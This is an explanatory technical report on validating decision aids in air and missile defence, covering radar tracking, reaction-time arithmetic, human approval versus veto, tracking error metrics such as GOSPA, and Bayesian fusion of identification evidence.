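# Validation of AI decision aids in air defence and radar-based systems

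## From radar echo to engagement decision

Air defence means finding the aircraft, missiles and drones that threaten a ship, a base or a city, and stopping them before they arrive. At least 89 militaries operate air defence systems, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Such a system has radars that search the sky, a command post where people and computers work out what the radars have found, and launchers or guns. Much of the software in the command post consists of decision aids, which are programs that inform or advise a human who makes the decisions. In air defence, the human must decide which objects are out there, what they are, how dangerous they are and which weapon to use.

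### One contact, step by step

When a frigate's radar transmits a pulse towards a missile approaching low over the sea, the missile reflects a little of the energy back as an echo. The delay gives the range (from 26 km away the round trip takes about 170 microseconds), the direction of the beam gives the bearing, and on most modern radars a shift in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the ship. Waves, rain and birds return echoes too, so the signal processor discards echoes that are too weak or come from objects moving too slowly. Each remaining echo becomes a plot, a single detection with a position and a time.

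A single plot could be noise, so the software starts a track only when later plots fall where a moving object would be. A track is a running estimate of one object's position, velocity and identity. Track management means starting, updating, merging, correcting and deleting tracks. Every later step uses the track rather than the echo, so a mistake in the track can carry through to those steps.

Identification then labels the track as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown. Friendly aircraft identify themselves through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio question-and-answer system. The missile does not reply, but a missing reply does not prove that a track is hostile, because a transponder can be broken, switched off or wrongly set. Crews therefore also look at flight plans, air routes and the track's behaviour.

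Threat evaluation then estimates how dangerous the track is to whatever the crew is defending. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, divide the estimate into capability and intent. Capability is easier to estimate and covers what the object is, what it carries and how close it is. Intent has to be guessed from speed, heading, altitude, radar emissions and recent manoeuvres, and they concede that the guess is often very subjective. They define threats as aircraft that track management has already classed as hostile, near hostile or unknown, so a system that uses this definition never gives a threat score to a hostile aircraft mislabelled as "friend".

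Weapon assignment chooses which weapon engages which threat, and when. The software can take the threats one at a time, giving the best available weapon to the most dangerous, or it can look for the best overall allocation. Somebody then decides whether to fire, under rules of engagement that set out when force is allowed. After firing, the crew uses the radar to assess the result. If the threat is still flying and there is time, the process repeats, which is called shoot-look-shoot. The best firing policy depends on the goal. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) prescribes one policy for clearing an attack as fast as possible and another for getting the most out of a limited stock of missiles.

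American doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, identifies 17 functions within those steps that require a decision. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a later project at the same school, models the naval version with 28 functions. The exact number of functions matters less than how the parts of the decision aid are connected. In the 2020 project's design, the aid's internal parts run in series, so a failure early on stops everything after it.

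### Who does what

On a warship, the chain runs through the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information centre. Operators at consoles watch the tracks and identify them. An air warfare officer follows the air picture and proposes engagements, and a missile operator prepares the weapon. The tactical action officer in the US Navy, or the principal warfare officer in the Royal Navy, directs the fight as a whole. The captain holds the authority to fire but can delegate it in advance, and usually has to for defence against fast missiles.

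A ground-based battery has fewer people in the control room. In a battery of Patriot, the American surface-to-air missile system, a tactical control officer and an assistant sit in a cabin some distance from the unmanned launchers. A battalion headquarters with a wider view of the sky normally decides whether to engage aircraft, but the battery has more freedom against ballistic missiles because there is no time to ask headquarters. Roux and van Vuuren describe the equivalent post more generally as a fire control operator, who uses software to help rank threats and choose weapons.

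A ship's threat evaluation mostly concerns one defended object, the ship itself, while a ground battery may have to protect several sites far apart, so its threat ranking depends on how much each site is worth as well as on the aircraft. Roux and van Vuuren treat the ground-based version of the combined software as support for the operator, but they report that navies often ran theirs fully automatically, with missiles as the main threat.

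### The time budget

The reason for using software at all is mostly arithmetic. Radar waves travel nearly straight and the earth curves, so a low object stays hidden until it comes over the radar horizon. In kilometres, that distance is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

For an antenna 16 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √5), or about 26 km. At 270 m/s, the missile covers that distance in about 95 seconds. An airliner at 10,000 m comes over the same radar's horizon at more than 400 km, which gives the radar crew nearly half an hour. Raising the antenna from 16 m to 25 m adds only 15 seconds of warning against the missile.

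The crew has only part of the 95 seconds to decide whether to fire. Suppose, for illustration, that they must destroy the missile at least 5 km out and that their interceptors average 600 m/s. Suppose also that they want 5 seconds to check whether the first shot missed, and time to fire a second if it did. The first interceptor must then launch no later than about 49 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon. A radar that turns once every four seconds and needs three plots for a firm track can take up to 12 of those seconds to establish one. That leaves about 37 seconds for identification, threat evaluation, weapon assignment and the decision to fire. Giving up the second shot would add 19 seconds.

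Jones and colleagues did a broader version of this calculation from open sources, dividing distances by speeds for eight Chinese, Russian and Iranian weapons against nine American radars. They simulated three of the results: 58.7 minutes for a Chinese drone detected by an early-warning radar, 9.72 minutes for a Chinese DF-21D missile detected by the same kind of radar, and 1.5 minutes for a DF-17 hypersonic missile detected by a ship's Aegis radar at 310 km. In the simulations, people made every decision in the slowest case and the software made every decision in the fastest. By the same calculation, a Patriot radar that detects the DF-17 at 100 km gives about 30 seconds. Jones and colleagues dropped two army radars with much shorter ranges because the crew would have had too little time to respond.

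The model does not include the timing of human decisions, which is left to future work, so it is better evidence of where time runs out than of how fast a crew can act. It also starts timing at the maximum range of the radar or the missile, whichever is shorter, without accounting for the horizon. It gives the defender 3.11 minutes against the Russian 3M-54 Kalibr, which flies at almost exactly the speed used above. The horizon would halve that time if the missile approached at an altitude of 5 m and the radar antenna were 16 m high.

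### Four kinds of software called AI

In 2019 the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, said that weapon systems 15 or 20 years old already contained artificial intelligence (quoted in Bode and Watts). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which an AI system learns from data and improves its own behaviour, and much of what Hill had in mind would not count. The paper recommends naming the particular system, because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. Test results for one type often do not apply to another either. At least four types of system matter here.

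The oldest decision aids use fixed rules. An engineer writes each rule as a condition and a consequence, such as "discard echoes slower than a set speed" or "raise an alarm if an unidentified track comes within a set distance". Wood and colleagues date decision support systems to the 1970s and describe the early ones as intricate decision trees. A reviewer can read every rule, but this will not reveal the situations the engineers did not anticipate.

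Probabilistic models weigh uncertain evidence. The Kalman filter, published in 1960 and still the basis of much tracking software, combines an object's predicted position with the newest plot according to the uncertainty of each. Bayesian networks, also long established, combine many clues into one probability for threat evaluation. Testers should check whether the probabilities match outcomes. For example, about 80% of the tracks given an 80% chance of being hostile should turn out to be hostile.

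Optimisers search for the best plan under a stated goal, which in weapon assignment is usually to minimise the expected value of the threats that survive. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the 1950s. It is hard because the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Ten weapons can be assigned to ten threats, one each, in more than 3.6 million ways. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the textbook formulation with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes to solve, while recent reformulations handle more than 10,000 of each, provided that all the targets are known at the start. An exact optimiser can prove that its plan is the best one for the numbers it received, but this gives little assurance about the plan if the hit probabilities among those numbers are wrong.

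Other models are learned from data, meaning that a training procedure sets their internal numbers from examples. Engineers have used them for years to recognise objects in images and radar returns. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also applied large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, to air defence decisions. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes a simulation at the German Aerospace Center in which a large language model assigned ten interceptors to ten incoming targets. Each answer took one to two seconds, and no target got through. A conventional solver was available as a backup if the model repeatedly gave faulty answers.

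Classical algorithms reportedly did about as well as the language model, but little can be concluded from this because the comparison used a single two-dimensional scenario with targets that did not manoeuvre. The language model also received the previous assignment each time, with an instruction to keep it unless a change was clearly better. Since the first assignment could come from a classical algorithm, a program that only repeated the assignment it was given might have scored as well.

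Other work keeps the language model further from the decision to fire. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) treats it as a tool for finding and summarising information, running on a closed network because cloud services could leak sensitive data. Demand for AI decision aids is also growing. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that fuses radar, video, satellite and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores. It wanted this done within five seconds, and preferably two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

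Reading a learned model's code reveals very little about how well it works. The evidence has to come from testing the model on data it was not trained on, and that evidence is weaker when the data in use differ from the test data (distribution shift).

### Approval and veto

The same recommendation can reach a human in two quite different ways. Under approval, the system fires only if somebody says yes. Under veto, it fires unless somebody says no in time. Bode and Watts set out five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

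- a human deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack;
- a human chooses from a list of targets that the program suggests;
- the program selects the target and needs human approval;
- the program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto;
- the program selects and attacks with no human involved.

Many air defence systems can switch between a manual mode, near the top of this list, and an automatic mode, near the bottom. The common terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't reliably distinguish the two. Bode and Watts put the approval level "on the loop" in their list, but elsewhere describe an operator who must approve weapon release as "in the loop". It is more useful to compare what happens when an overloaded or distracted crew does nothing. If the system needs the crew's approval to fire, the missile gets through, but if the crew can only veto, the system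 shoots down whatever the software has selected.

Bode and Watts argue that the distinction between systems that need an operator's approval to fire and systems that fire unless the operator vetoes can disappear in practice. When the software works at machine speed, the operator has no time to form a separate view, so approval amounts to a limited time to object. They seem right about the quality of the operator's judgement, and their argument is relevant to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. But the two kinds of system still differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. A system that needs approval holds fire and may let an attack through, whereas one that fires unless vetoed may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

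### Two errors

Those accidents are either mistaken engagements or missed threats. In a mistaken engagement, the defenders fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft, as the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner. In a missed threat, they fail to detect, recognise or engage a hostile object in time.

Reducing missed threats tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa, whether or not the system uses AI. Suppose an aid gives each track a threat score and flags every track above a threshold. Harmless tracks score 40 on average and hostile ones 60. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

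| Threshold | Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile tracks not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 7% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 55 | 7% | 31% |

Changing the threshold can reduce false alarms or missed threats, but not both. The problem is worse because harmless traffic usually far outnumbers attackers. With 200 harmless tracks and 2 hostile ones, even the strictest threshold in the table flags about 13 harmless tracks, along with one or two real threats. The crew can still sort the threats from the false alarms before firing, if it has time.

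Both error rates fall together only when the two groups of scores overlap less. If hostile tracks averaged 70, a threshold of 55 would reduce both rates to 7%. Reducing the overlap requires better sensors, better models or a longer look at the track, and a longer look uses up more of the 37 seconds.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A radar filter at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, shows that a system can pass the first check and fail the second.

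NORAD's radars discard slow echoes using what General Glen VanHerck, then its commander, called "velocity gates" in remarks that DefenseScoop reported in February 2023. NORAD had set up its sensors to find long-range bombers and cruise missiles, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, and the gates are sensible for that purpose. A verification test could feed in echoes of known speed and check that the gates remove only the slow ones. After a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across North America, VanHerck acknowledged that NORAD had failed to detect earlier ones. NORAD has not published the filter's specification or test results, so we can only infer that the gates worked as specified. If they did, they passed verification but failed validation, because users needed warning of slow objects too.

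To miss fewer objects, NORAD lowered its radar filter thresholds to admit slower objects with smaller echoes, but this also increased the risk of false alarms. Many more contacts appeared, and within days fighters had shot down three objects that President Biden later described as most likely private, recreational or research balloons.

Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for a stated purpose. It matters because nobody can stage enough real attacks to test an air defence system fully, so much of the evidence has to come from simulated ones. Accreditation applies only to the stated purpose, so a simulation accredited for bombers and cruise missiles could have run thousands of raids against NORAD's filter without including a balloon.

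## Forming and maintaining tracks, and measuring how well it is done

Each time the radar scans, tracking software predicts where each tracked object should now be, matches the new plots to those predictions and corrects each track with its matching plot. It also starts tracks for plots that match nothing and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a plot. Each step has its own typical errors, which an operator usually cannot detect from the finished track.

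### The tracking cycle

Suppose the last estimate put an aircraft 40,000 m from the radar, closing at 250 m/s, and the radar scans every four seconds. The simplest prediction, which assumes constant velocity, is that the aircraft will be 39,000 m away at the next scan. This prediction is uncertain because the aircraft may accelerate and the last estimate was not exact. In this example, the standard deviation is 100 m for the prediction error and 50 m for the radar's measurement error.

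The software then draws a gate around the prediction and considers only the plots inside it. The gap between the prediction and a genuine plot has a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 m, so a gate that extends three standard deviations in each direction reaches 335 m from the prediction. An aircraft that starts a 5 g turn just after a scan will be nearly 400 m from the predicted point by the next scan, and the software may lose it. A wider gate would include the turning aircraft, but doubling the gate's radius quadruples its area and the number of false plots inside.

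When gates overlap, the software has to choose which plot belongs to which track. This step is called data association. *Stone Soup* (2025), a paper that uses the open-source tracking library of the same name, describes it as a key challenge and lists the main types of solution. The simplest tracker keeps only the pairing with the smallest total distance. Joint probabilistic data association combines the plausible pairings, weighted by their probability. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several pairings until later plots favour one, but has to prune them because their number grows quickly. Methods based on random finite sets treat the number of objects as another unknown.

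A wrong pairing can swap two tracks. If an airliner and a hostile aircraft cross within a few hundred metres of each other, both plots may fall in both gates. If the software then pairs each plot with the wrong track, each track keeps its label but follows the other aircraft. The airliner is now labelled "hostile", and neither track shows a gap or a jump.

Once the software has chosen a plot, it corrects the track. The Kalman filter moves the prediction part of the way towards the plot, by a fraction called the gain:

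gain = 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8

If the plot is at 39,200 m, the new estimate is 39,000 + 0.8 × 200 = 39,160 m. Its standard deviation falls to √(0.2 × 100²), or about 45 m. The full filter does the same for position and velocity together, so it can correct an aircraft's speed from plots that contain only positions.

The 45 m figure depends only on the assumed uncertainties, so it would be the same wherever in the gate the plot had fallen. If engineers have assumed too little manoeuvring, the filter gives a wrong position with too small an uncertainty. It also narrows the gate and so rejects the plots that would have corrected the error.

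A plot that matches no existing track starts a tentative track, which becomes firm after M detections in N scans. Suppose a real aircraft produces a plot on 90% of scans, and a false plot appears in an empty gate on 5%. With the first plot included in the count, the common rules perform as follows.

| Rule | False starts that become firm tracks | Real aircraft that become firm tracks at the first attempt |
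|---|---|---|
| 2 detections in 2 scans | 5% | 90% |
| 3 detections in 3 scans | 0.25% | 81% |
| 3 detections in 4 scans | 0.7% | 97% |

A radar with 1,000 false plots per scan would create about 50 false tracks per scan under the 2-in-2 rule and about seven under the 3-in-4 rule. The 3-in-4 rule can also take one scan longer than the 3-in-3 rule, which uses up another four of the frigate's 95 seconds in the earlier example.

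Deletion rules involve a similar compromise. Deleting a track too early breaks one flight into several tracks, and the crew may have to identify the aircraft again. If the tracker waits too long, it keeps a track that no longer follows an aircraft and can pick up a plot from something else. The trackers in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a study funded by the UK Ministry of Defence, delete a track after three time steps without a plot. One of them reattaches a new track to a recently deleted one if the motion fits, which reduced track breaks by about 30% on recorded drone flights.

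Combining several sensors fills gaps in coverage but adds another source of error. A radar whose north alignment is off by half a degree misplaces an aircraft 150 km away by 1.3 km. The software may then show one aircraft as two, and the crew may identify one track as a friend and leave the other unknown. Looser matching removes duplicates but risks merging two real aircraft into one track. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024, also had track faults.

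Manufacturers say they have dealt with these problems. Northrop Grumman announced that during a three-week exercise in Arizona, its IBCS command system corrected radar biases, separated closely spaced objects and kept tracks that individual sensors had lost. Shephard Media's *Northrop's IBCS tested in joint environment* reports that a dozen aircraft types or platforms took part but gives no error rates, so the announcement shows little more than that the functions worked at least some of the time.

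### What learned methods replace

Learned models can replace a single step, such as detection or association, or most of the cycle. Many recent ones use transformers, the network design behind large language models. A transformer compares every item in a set with every other, which suits matching plots to tracks. One tracker of this kind, Track-MT3, processes the plots from the last 20 frames together and produces a set of tracks directly.

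Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, keep more of the classical cycle of prediction, association and update, but use neural networks to score the possible pairings, adjust the Kalman gain and estimate whether each object still exists. They tested their tracker on 150 simulated runs at three levels of difficulty, from 5 false plots per frame and 95% detection to 15 false plots and 85% detection. Its average GOSPA, an error score defined in the next part of this section, was 0.88, against 1.07 for the best classical tracker and 1.09 for Track-MT3. It took 31 milliseconds per frame, against 81 for the classical tracker and 117 for Track-MT3.

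The association step accounted for much of the improvement. The full tracker discourages two tracks from using the same plot. When Liu and Dai removed that constraint, the penalty for false tracks at the hardest level rose more than fivefold.

It is much less clear how far the result carries over to a real radar. The training and test runs came from the same simulator at the same three difficulty levels, so the test involved almost no distribution shift. At the easiest level, objects flew in straight lines and the simulated radar had no measurement error. At the hardest level, the new tracker barely beat Track-MT3 (1.65 against 1.68) and had slightly higher penalties for both missed objects and false tracks.

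The Ministry of Defence study gives a better idea of what can happen outside a simulator, although its trackers are probabilistic models rather than neural networks. It tested seven trackers on 100 simulated data sets and on recordings from six drone trials, made with a Thales GameKeeper radar in semi-urban areas. For five of the trackers, the table gives the share of flight time during which each had a track on the object.

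| Tracker | Simulated data | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| New tracker, with reattachment | 99% | 86% |
| DiGiT, an earlier tracker of a related type | 85% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbour | 97% | 82% |
| Random finite set (PHD filter) | 92% | 77% |
| Message passing, with several motion models | 98% | 62% |

The ranking changed on the recordings, where the tracker that had been last in simulation came first and one of the best came last. The nearest-neighbour tracker followed the drones fairly well but produced an average of 4.85 tracks for each one, up from 2.86 in simulation. Six trials are too few to show which tracker is best. Nobody could count false tracks on the recordings either, because only the drones carried a navigation system to record their true positions. DiGiT had produced the most false tracks in simulation. Still, the change in ranking is good evidence against choosing a tracker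 on simulated results alone.

Training data can combine recorded and simulated data. *KOSS* (2025) trained a tracker on 15 minutes of position broadcasts from 503 aircraft around airports in Tokyo and Incheon, with simulated radar noise added. It then tested the tracker on plots recorded by a working secondary radar, which receives replies from aircraft transponders. Those plots had no labels, and without a record of the true positions a tester cannot measure tracking error directly. The training data also poorly represents how an attacker flies, because it comes from aircraft that were broadcasting their positions on the way to an airport.

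Training data can determine whether a learned detector outperforms a classical one. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a neural detector did worse than the classical method when trained on a basic dataset. It did clearly better, at the same permitted false alarm rate, once the training data also included empty scenes, contrasting examples and lower-bandwidth signals, but it still generalised poorly to faint echoes with frequency disturbances. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) reports that, amid strong, irregular echoes from the sea surface, a learned detector beat existing methods in every scenario tested. The paper leaves closely spaced targets, whose tracks are most likely to swap, to future work.

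### Separating drones from birds

Small drones return about as much radar energy as birds, as *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes, and they fly at similar speeds and heights. A good track therefore does not settle which of the two the radar has found. Classifiers look instead for micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an echo. The shift is

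2 × speed towards the radar / wavelength.

A rotor blade tip moving at 100 m/s shifts a 1.3 GHz signal by about 870 Hz and a 24 GHz signal by 16,000 Hz. A drone's rotors spread the echo over a wide band of frequencies, while a bird's wingbeats produce a narrower, slower pattern.

White (2024), in *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, trained a neural network on recordings of 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks over central Birmingham, at ranges of up to 5 km. The network classified drones with more than 98% accuracy when their rotor signatures were visible, and about 90% when they were not. *A Classification Algorithm of UAV and Bird Target* (2026) combined recorded echoes from two radar bands and reached 97.5% accuracy.

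These are strong results, but birds, like other harmless traffic, outnumber attackers. Mislabelling 2.5% of 1,000 bird tracks as drones produces 25 false alerts. Short recordings from one flight also resemble each other closely, so splitting them between the training and test sets makes a classifier look better than it will be on a new flight. Holding out whole flights, and preferably whole sites and drone models, gives a more realistic estimate.

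### GOSPA and identity swaps

A tracker can misplace objects, miss them or invent them, and GOSPA (generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment) combines these errors into one number. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, define it, at a single moment, as the smallest value that any pairing of objects with tracks can give for

[sum of dᵖ + (cᵖ / 2) × (missed objects + false tracks)]^(1/p)

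Here d is the distance between an object and its paired track. The cut-off c is the largest distance at which a track still counts as following an object, and a higher p gives large errors more weight. Take p = 2 and c = 1,000 m. If two tracks are off by 100 m and 200 m, one aircraft has no track and one track has no aircraft, then

GOSPA = √(100² + 200² + 2 × 1,000² / 2) = √1,050,000 ≈ 1,025 m.

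The missed aircraft and the false track contribute 95% of the total under the square root. Perfect positions for the other two tracks would lower the score only to 1,000 m. Choosing c therefore means judging how many metres of position error should count as equal to a missed aircraft, and a tester should make that judgement before seeing the results.

GOSPA improves on an older score, OSPA, which gives the same result for one false track in an empty sky as for ten. With the settings above, GOSPA gives 707 m for one false track and 2,236 m for ten. However, it still penalises a missed object and a false track equally, although an undetected missile is usually far worse than a track on a flock of birds.

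Basic GOSPA also does not penalise identity swaps, because it uses only positions and pairs objects with tracks afresh at every moment. After the airliner and the hostile aircraft exchange tracks, each still has a track nearby, so the score stays the same even though the hostile label is now on the airliner.

*A metric on the space of finite sets of trajectories* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) closed this gap by scoring whole trajectories. The metric adds a penalty, γᵖ, whenever an object's matching track changes to a different one, and half that penalty when an object gains or loses a matching track. If two aircraft exchange tracks, it adds the full penalty twice.

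Suppose two tracks follow two aircraft for ten scans, with errors of 100 m and 200 m, and swap aircraft halfway through. With p = 2 and no switching penalty, the score is √(10 × 50,000), or 707 m. A switching penalty γ of 100 m raises the score only to 721 m, while a γ of 1,000 m raises it to 1,581 m. *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking* (2024) derives rules for choosing the penalty so that the score reflects both brief and lasting changes.

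In Liu and Dai's results, the best classical tracker and Track-MT3 were nearly level on basic GOSPA, at 1.07 and 1.09, but scored 1.18 and 1.44 on the trajectory version. With the settings used, the gap between a tracker's two scores equals about 9 full switches in an 80-frame run for the classical tracker, about 10 for Liu and Dai's own tracker and about 28 for Track-MT3. Their tracker's advantage over the classical one therefore seems to come from more accurate positions and fewer missed or false objects, not from fewer identity switches.

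Other variants address narrower problems. *A time-weighted metric for sets of trajectories to assess multi-object tracking algorithms* (2021) allows different weights at different times, so a tester could penalise a swap just before an engagement more heavily than one an hour earlier. *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA* (2025) also accounts for the uncertainty that a tracker reports, which would help testers identify a filter that reports low uncertainty when its estimates are wrong. But a swap between two airliners still receives the same penalty as one between an airliner and an attacker, unless the tester adds that distinction separately.

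### The air picture attributes

The US military instead measured the errors separately. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight attributes of the picture that connected units share. Three concern identity, and the table groups them together.

| Attribute | What testers measure | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of objects with at least one track | 100% |
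| Clarity | Tracks per tracked object; share of tracks with no object | 1; 0% |
| Continuity | Rate of track number changes; longest unbroken track as a share of flight time | 0; 100% |
| Kinematic accuracy | Root-mean-square errors in position and velocity | 0 |
| Identity | Shares of tracked objects with any identity, the correct one, and conflicting ones | 100%; 100%; 0% |
| Commonality | Share of tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity | 100% |

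If 20 aircraft are in the area and 18 of them have a total of 21 tracks, completeness is 90% and there are 1.17 tracks per tracked aircraft. If two more tracks correspond to no aircraft, 9% of all tracks are spurious. A tester can see from these figures, but not from a single GOSPA score, that duplicates are the larger problem.

An identity swap also affects some of the attributes. Each of the two aircraft gets a new track number, which worsens continuity, and identity correctness falls if the labels move with the numbers. Commonality may not change, because it measures agreement between units. It can be 100% even if every ship and battery displays the same wrong label.

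Researchers do not always use these names in the same way. The Ministry of Defence study uses "continuity" for the share of flight time with a track, which is much closer to what the task force calls "completeness". All these scores also depend on knowing where the aircraft really were. The task force warns that in live exercises with uncontrolled commercial traffic, testers cannot always tell a false track from a real aircraft that nobody instrumented.

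### Good averages and single aircraft

Most published scores are averages over many aircraft and long periods, so they can hide an error that matters to a crew deciding whether to fire on one aircraft at one moment. For example, in an hour-long exercise with 100 aircraft, all might be correctly identified until an airliner and a hostile aircraft swap tracks six minutes before the end. If the crew fires on the track labelled "hostile" during those six minutes, it fires on the airliner. The labels are wrong for only 12 of the 6,000 aircraft-minutes, however, so average identity correctness is still 99.8%.

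The task force's formulas can make this problem worse. They weight many averages by the number of objects present, which stops long quiet periods from dominating the score. But an error on a lone aircraft at night then counts for little beside an hour of busy traffic, even though that aircraft may be the one the crew has to decide about.

Tracking errors also cluster in situations such as crossings, close formations, sharp turns and gaps in radar coverage. Validation for engagement decisions should therefore report results for each of these separately, and check whether the track was on the right aircraft when the crew had to decide. If the exercise above included five close crossings, one of which caused the swap, the observed swap rate at crossings was 20%. Five crossings are too few to measure that rate well. Even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate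 from less than 1% to about 70%, despite the 6,000 aircraft-minutes behind the average.

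## Deciding whether a track is friend, neutral or hostile

A track gives an aircraft's position and velocity but doesn't show which side it belongs to. Identification software infers this from other evidence, most of which can only show that an aircraft is friendly or civilian. Direct evidence of hostility, such as an attack, usually comes late. A hostile label therefore often depends on missing evidence, such as the lack of an IFF reply or a matching flight plan. A friendly aircraft can lack both if its transponder is faulty and its route was changed late.

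### Sources of identity evidence

The most direct way to identify an aircraft is to send it a signal and check the reply. Civil air traffic control does this with secondary radar, which adds an aircraft's identity and altitude to the track from an ordinary radar, as European Security & Defence (2022) explains. Military identification friend or foe (IFF) works similarly, but uses coded signals to which a hostile aircraft should not be able to reply correctly. Jamming can prevent IFF from confirming that an aircraft is friendly, as *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes. IFF failures have contributed to shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

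| Evidence | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A correct coded reply strongly suggests a friend | Transponder off, broken or wrongly set; jamming; a reply matched to a neighbouring track |
| Civil transponder | The identity and altitude that the aircraft reports | Some aircraft do not transmit, and a reported identity may be false |
| Flight plan or air corridor | A scheduled or permitted flight | Delays and diversions; any aircraft can fly along a corridor |
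| Data-link position report | Where a friendly unit believes it is | Late reports, navigation errors, a match to the wrong track |
| Speed and height | Which types of aircraft are possible | Airliners and military transports fly alike |
| Radar signature | The type of aircraft | Noise, unfamiliar viewing angles, types missing from the training data |

Even a perfect classifier of aircraft types would not settle identity, because opposing air forces sometimes fly the same type.

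No source is decisive, so the software needs error rates for each one, measured separately for friends and hostile aircraft. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, sets these out in a small table for each source. In its example, which uses invented values, 60% of friends and 10% of hostile aircraft give a positive IFF reply, so a positive reply is six times as common among friends. Silence is only 2.25 times as common among hostile aircraft (90% against 40%), so it is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

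### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule combines a new piece of evidence with what the crew already knew:

odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of hostile aircraft that produce the evidence, divided by the share of harmless aircraft that produce it.

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, and that an aid correctly classifies 98% of the hostile tracks and 98% of the harmless ones. It flags 49 of the hostile tracks, but also 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. About 20% of its 248 alarms are therefore correct.

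The same aid's alarms would be much more reliable during a heavy attack. With 500 hostile tracks among the 10,000, 72% of them would be real. A crew that learns how far to trust the alarms in one situation may therefore be badly wrong in the other, even though the aid has not changed.

Ralston goes a step further and includes the cost of each mistake. His software declares an aircraft hostile only if the combined likelihood ratio exceeds

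(friends / hostile aircraft) × cost ratio.

The cost ratio compares the harm of declaring a friend hostile with the harm of failing to declare a hostile aircraft, each measured against the more cautious label "unknown, assume enemy". In his example the ratio is 9. If 90% of aircraft are friends, the evidence must reach a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81 for the software to declare an aircraft hostile. His four sources of evidence are IFF, a visual observer, a target-recognition system and a command network. Together they reach 81 for only 13% of hostile aircraft. The software labels another 65% "unknown, assume enemy" and 9% "friend".

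If 99% of aircraft are friends, the threshold rises to 891. The strongest evidence the four sources can produce is no reply on IFF and "hostile" from the other three, which gives a ratio of only 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270, so the software never declares anything hostile. This is the right policy for such weak evidence, given the assumed harm from each kind of error, though a crew might mistake it for a fault.

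The result is only as accurate as the error tables. Ralston thinks these are probably the hardest part to obtain, because each source's performance changes with range, altitude and viewing angle. He suggests using an expert panel's judgement as a stopgap. Software that relies on a panel's guesses can still display a probability to the nearest percentage point, so testers should find out where the numbers in the tables came from before they rely on it.

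### Two checks that share a fault

More evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent. Suppose a second check of the same quality examines the 248 flagged tracks. It flags 48 of the 49 hostile ones again, but only 4 of the 199 harmless ones, so a track with two flags is hostile about 92% of the time. If the crew acts only on double flags, it misses one more hostile track. Ralston found a similar benefit when he added three mediocre but independent sources to his four. At a setting that declared half of the hostile aircraft hostile, the share of friends wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%.

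If both checks use the same IFF feed, and a fault in it has hidden the replies of the 199 harmless aircraft, the second check will flag the same 199 again. A track flagged by both checks is then still hostile only about 20% of the time, but software that assumes the checks are independent will display a 92% probability that it is hostile.

Partial dependence is more common and harder to notice. If the second check repeats the first one's answer half the time and is independent otherwise, it also flags about 101 of the 199 harmless tracks that the first check flagged. A track flagged by both checks then has a 32% chance of being hostile, which is much closer to the figure for one check than to that for two independent checks.

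Command networks can create this kind of dependence. Ralston points out that identity information on a network may already include earlier electronic identification attempts and visual sightings. A report from another ship then looks like confirmation, although it may come from a similar sensor with the same weakness. NATO's standard for combining identity data, *STANAG 4162*, has a chapter on dependencies between sources in its 2009 edition, which has since been replaced by a newer one. Testers can look for these dependencies by disconnecting or corrupting one feed at a time and counting how many of the checks go wrong on the same tracks.

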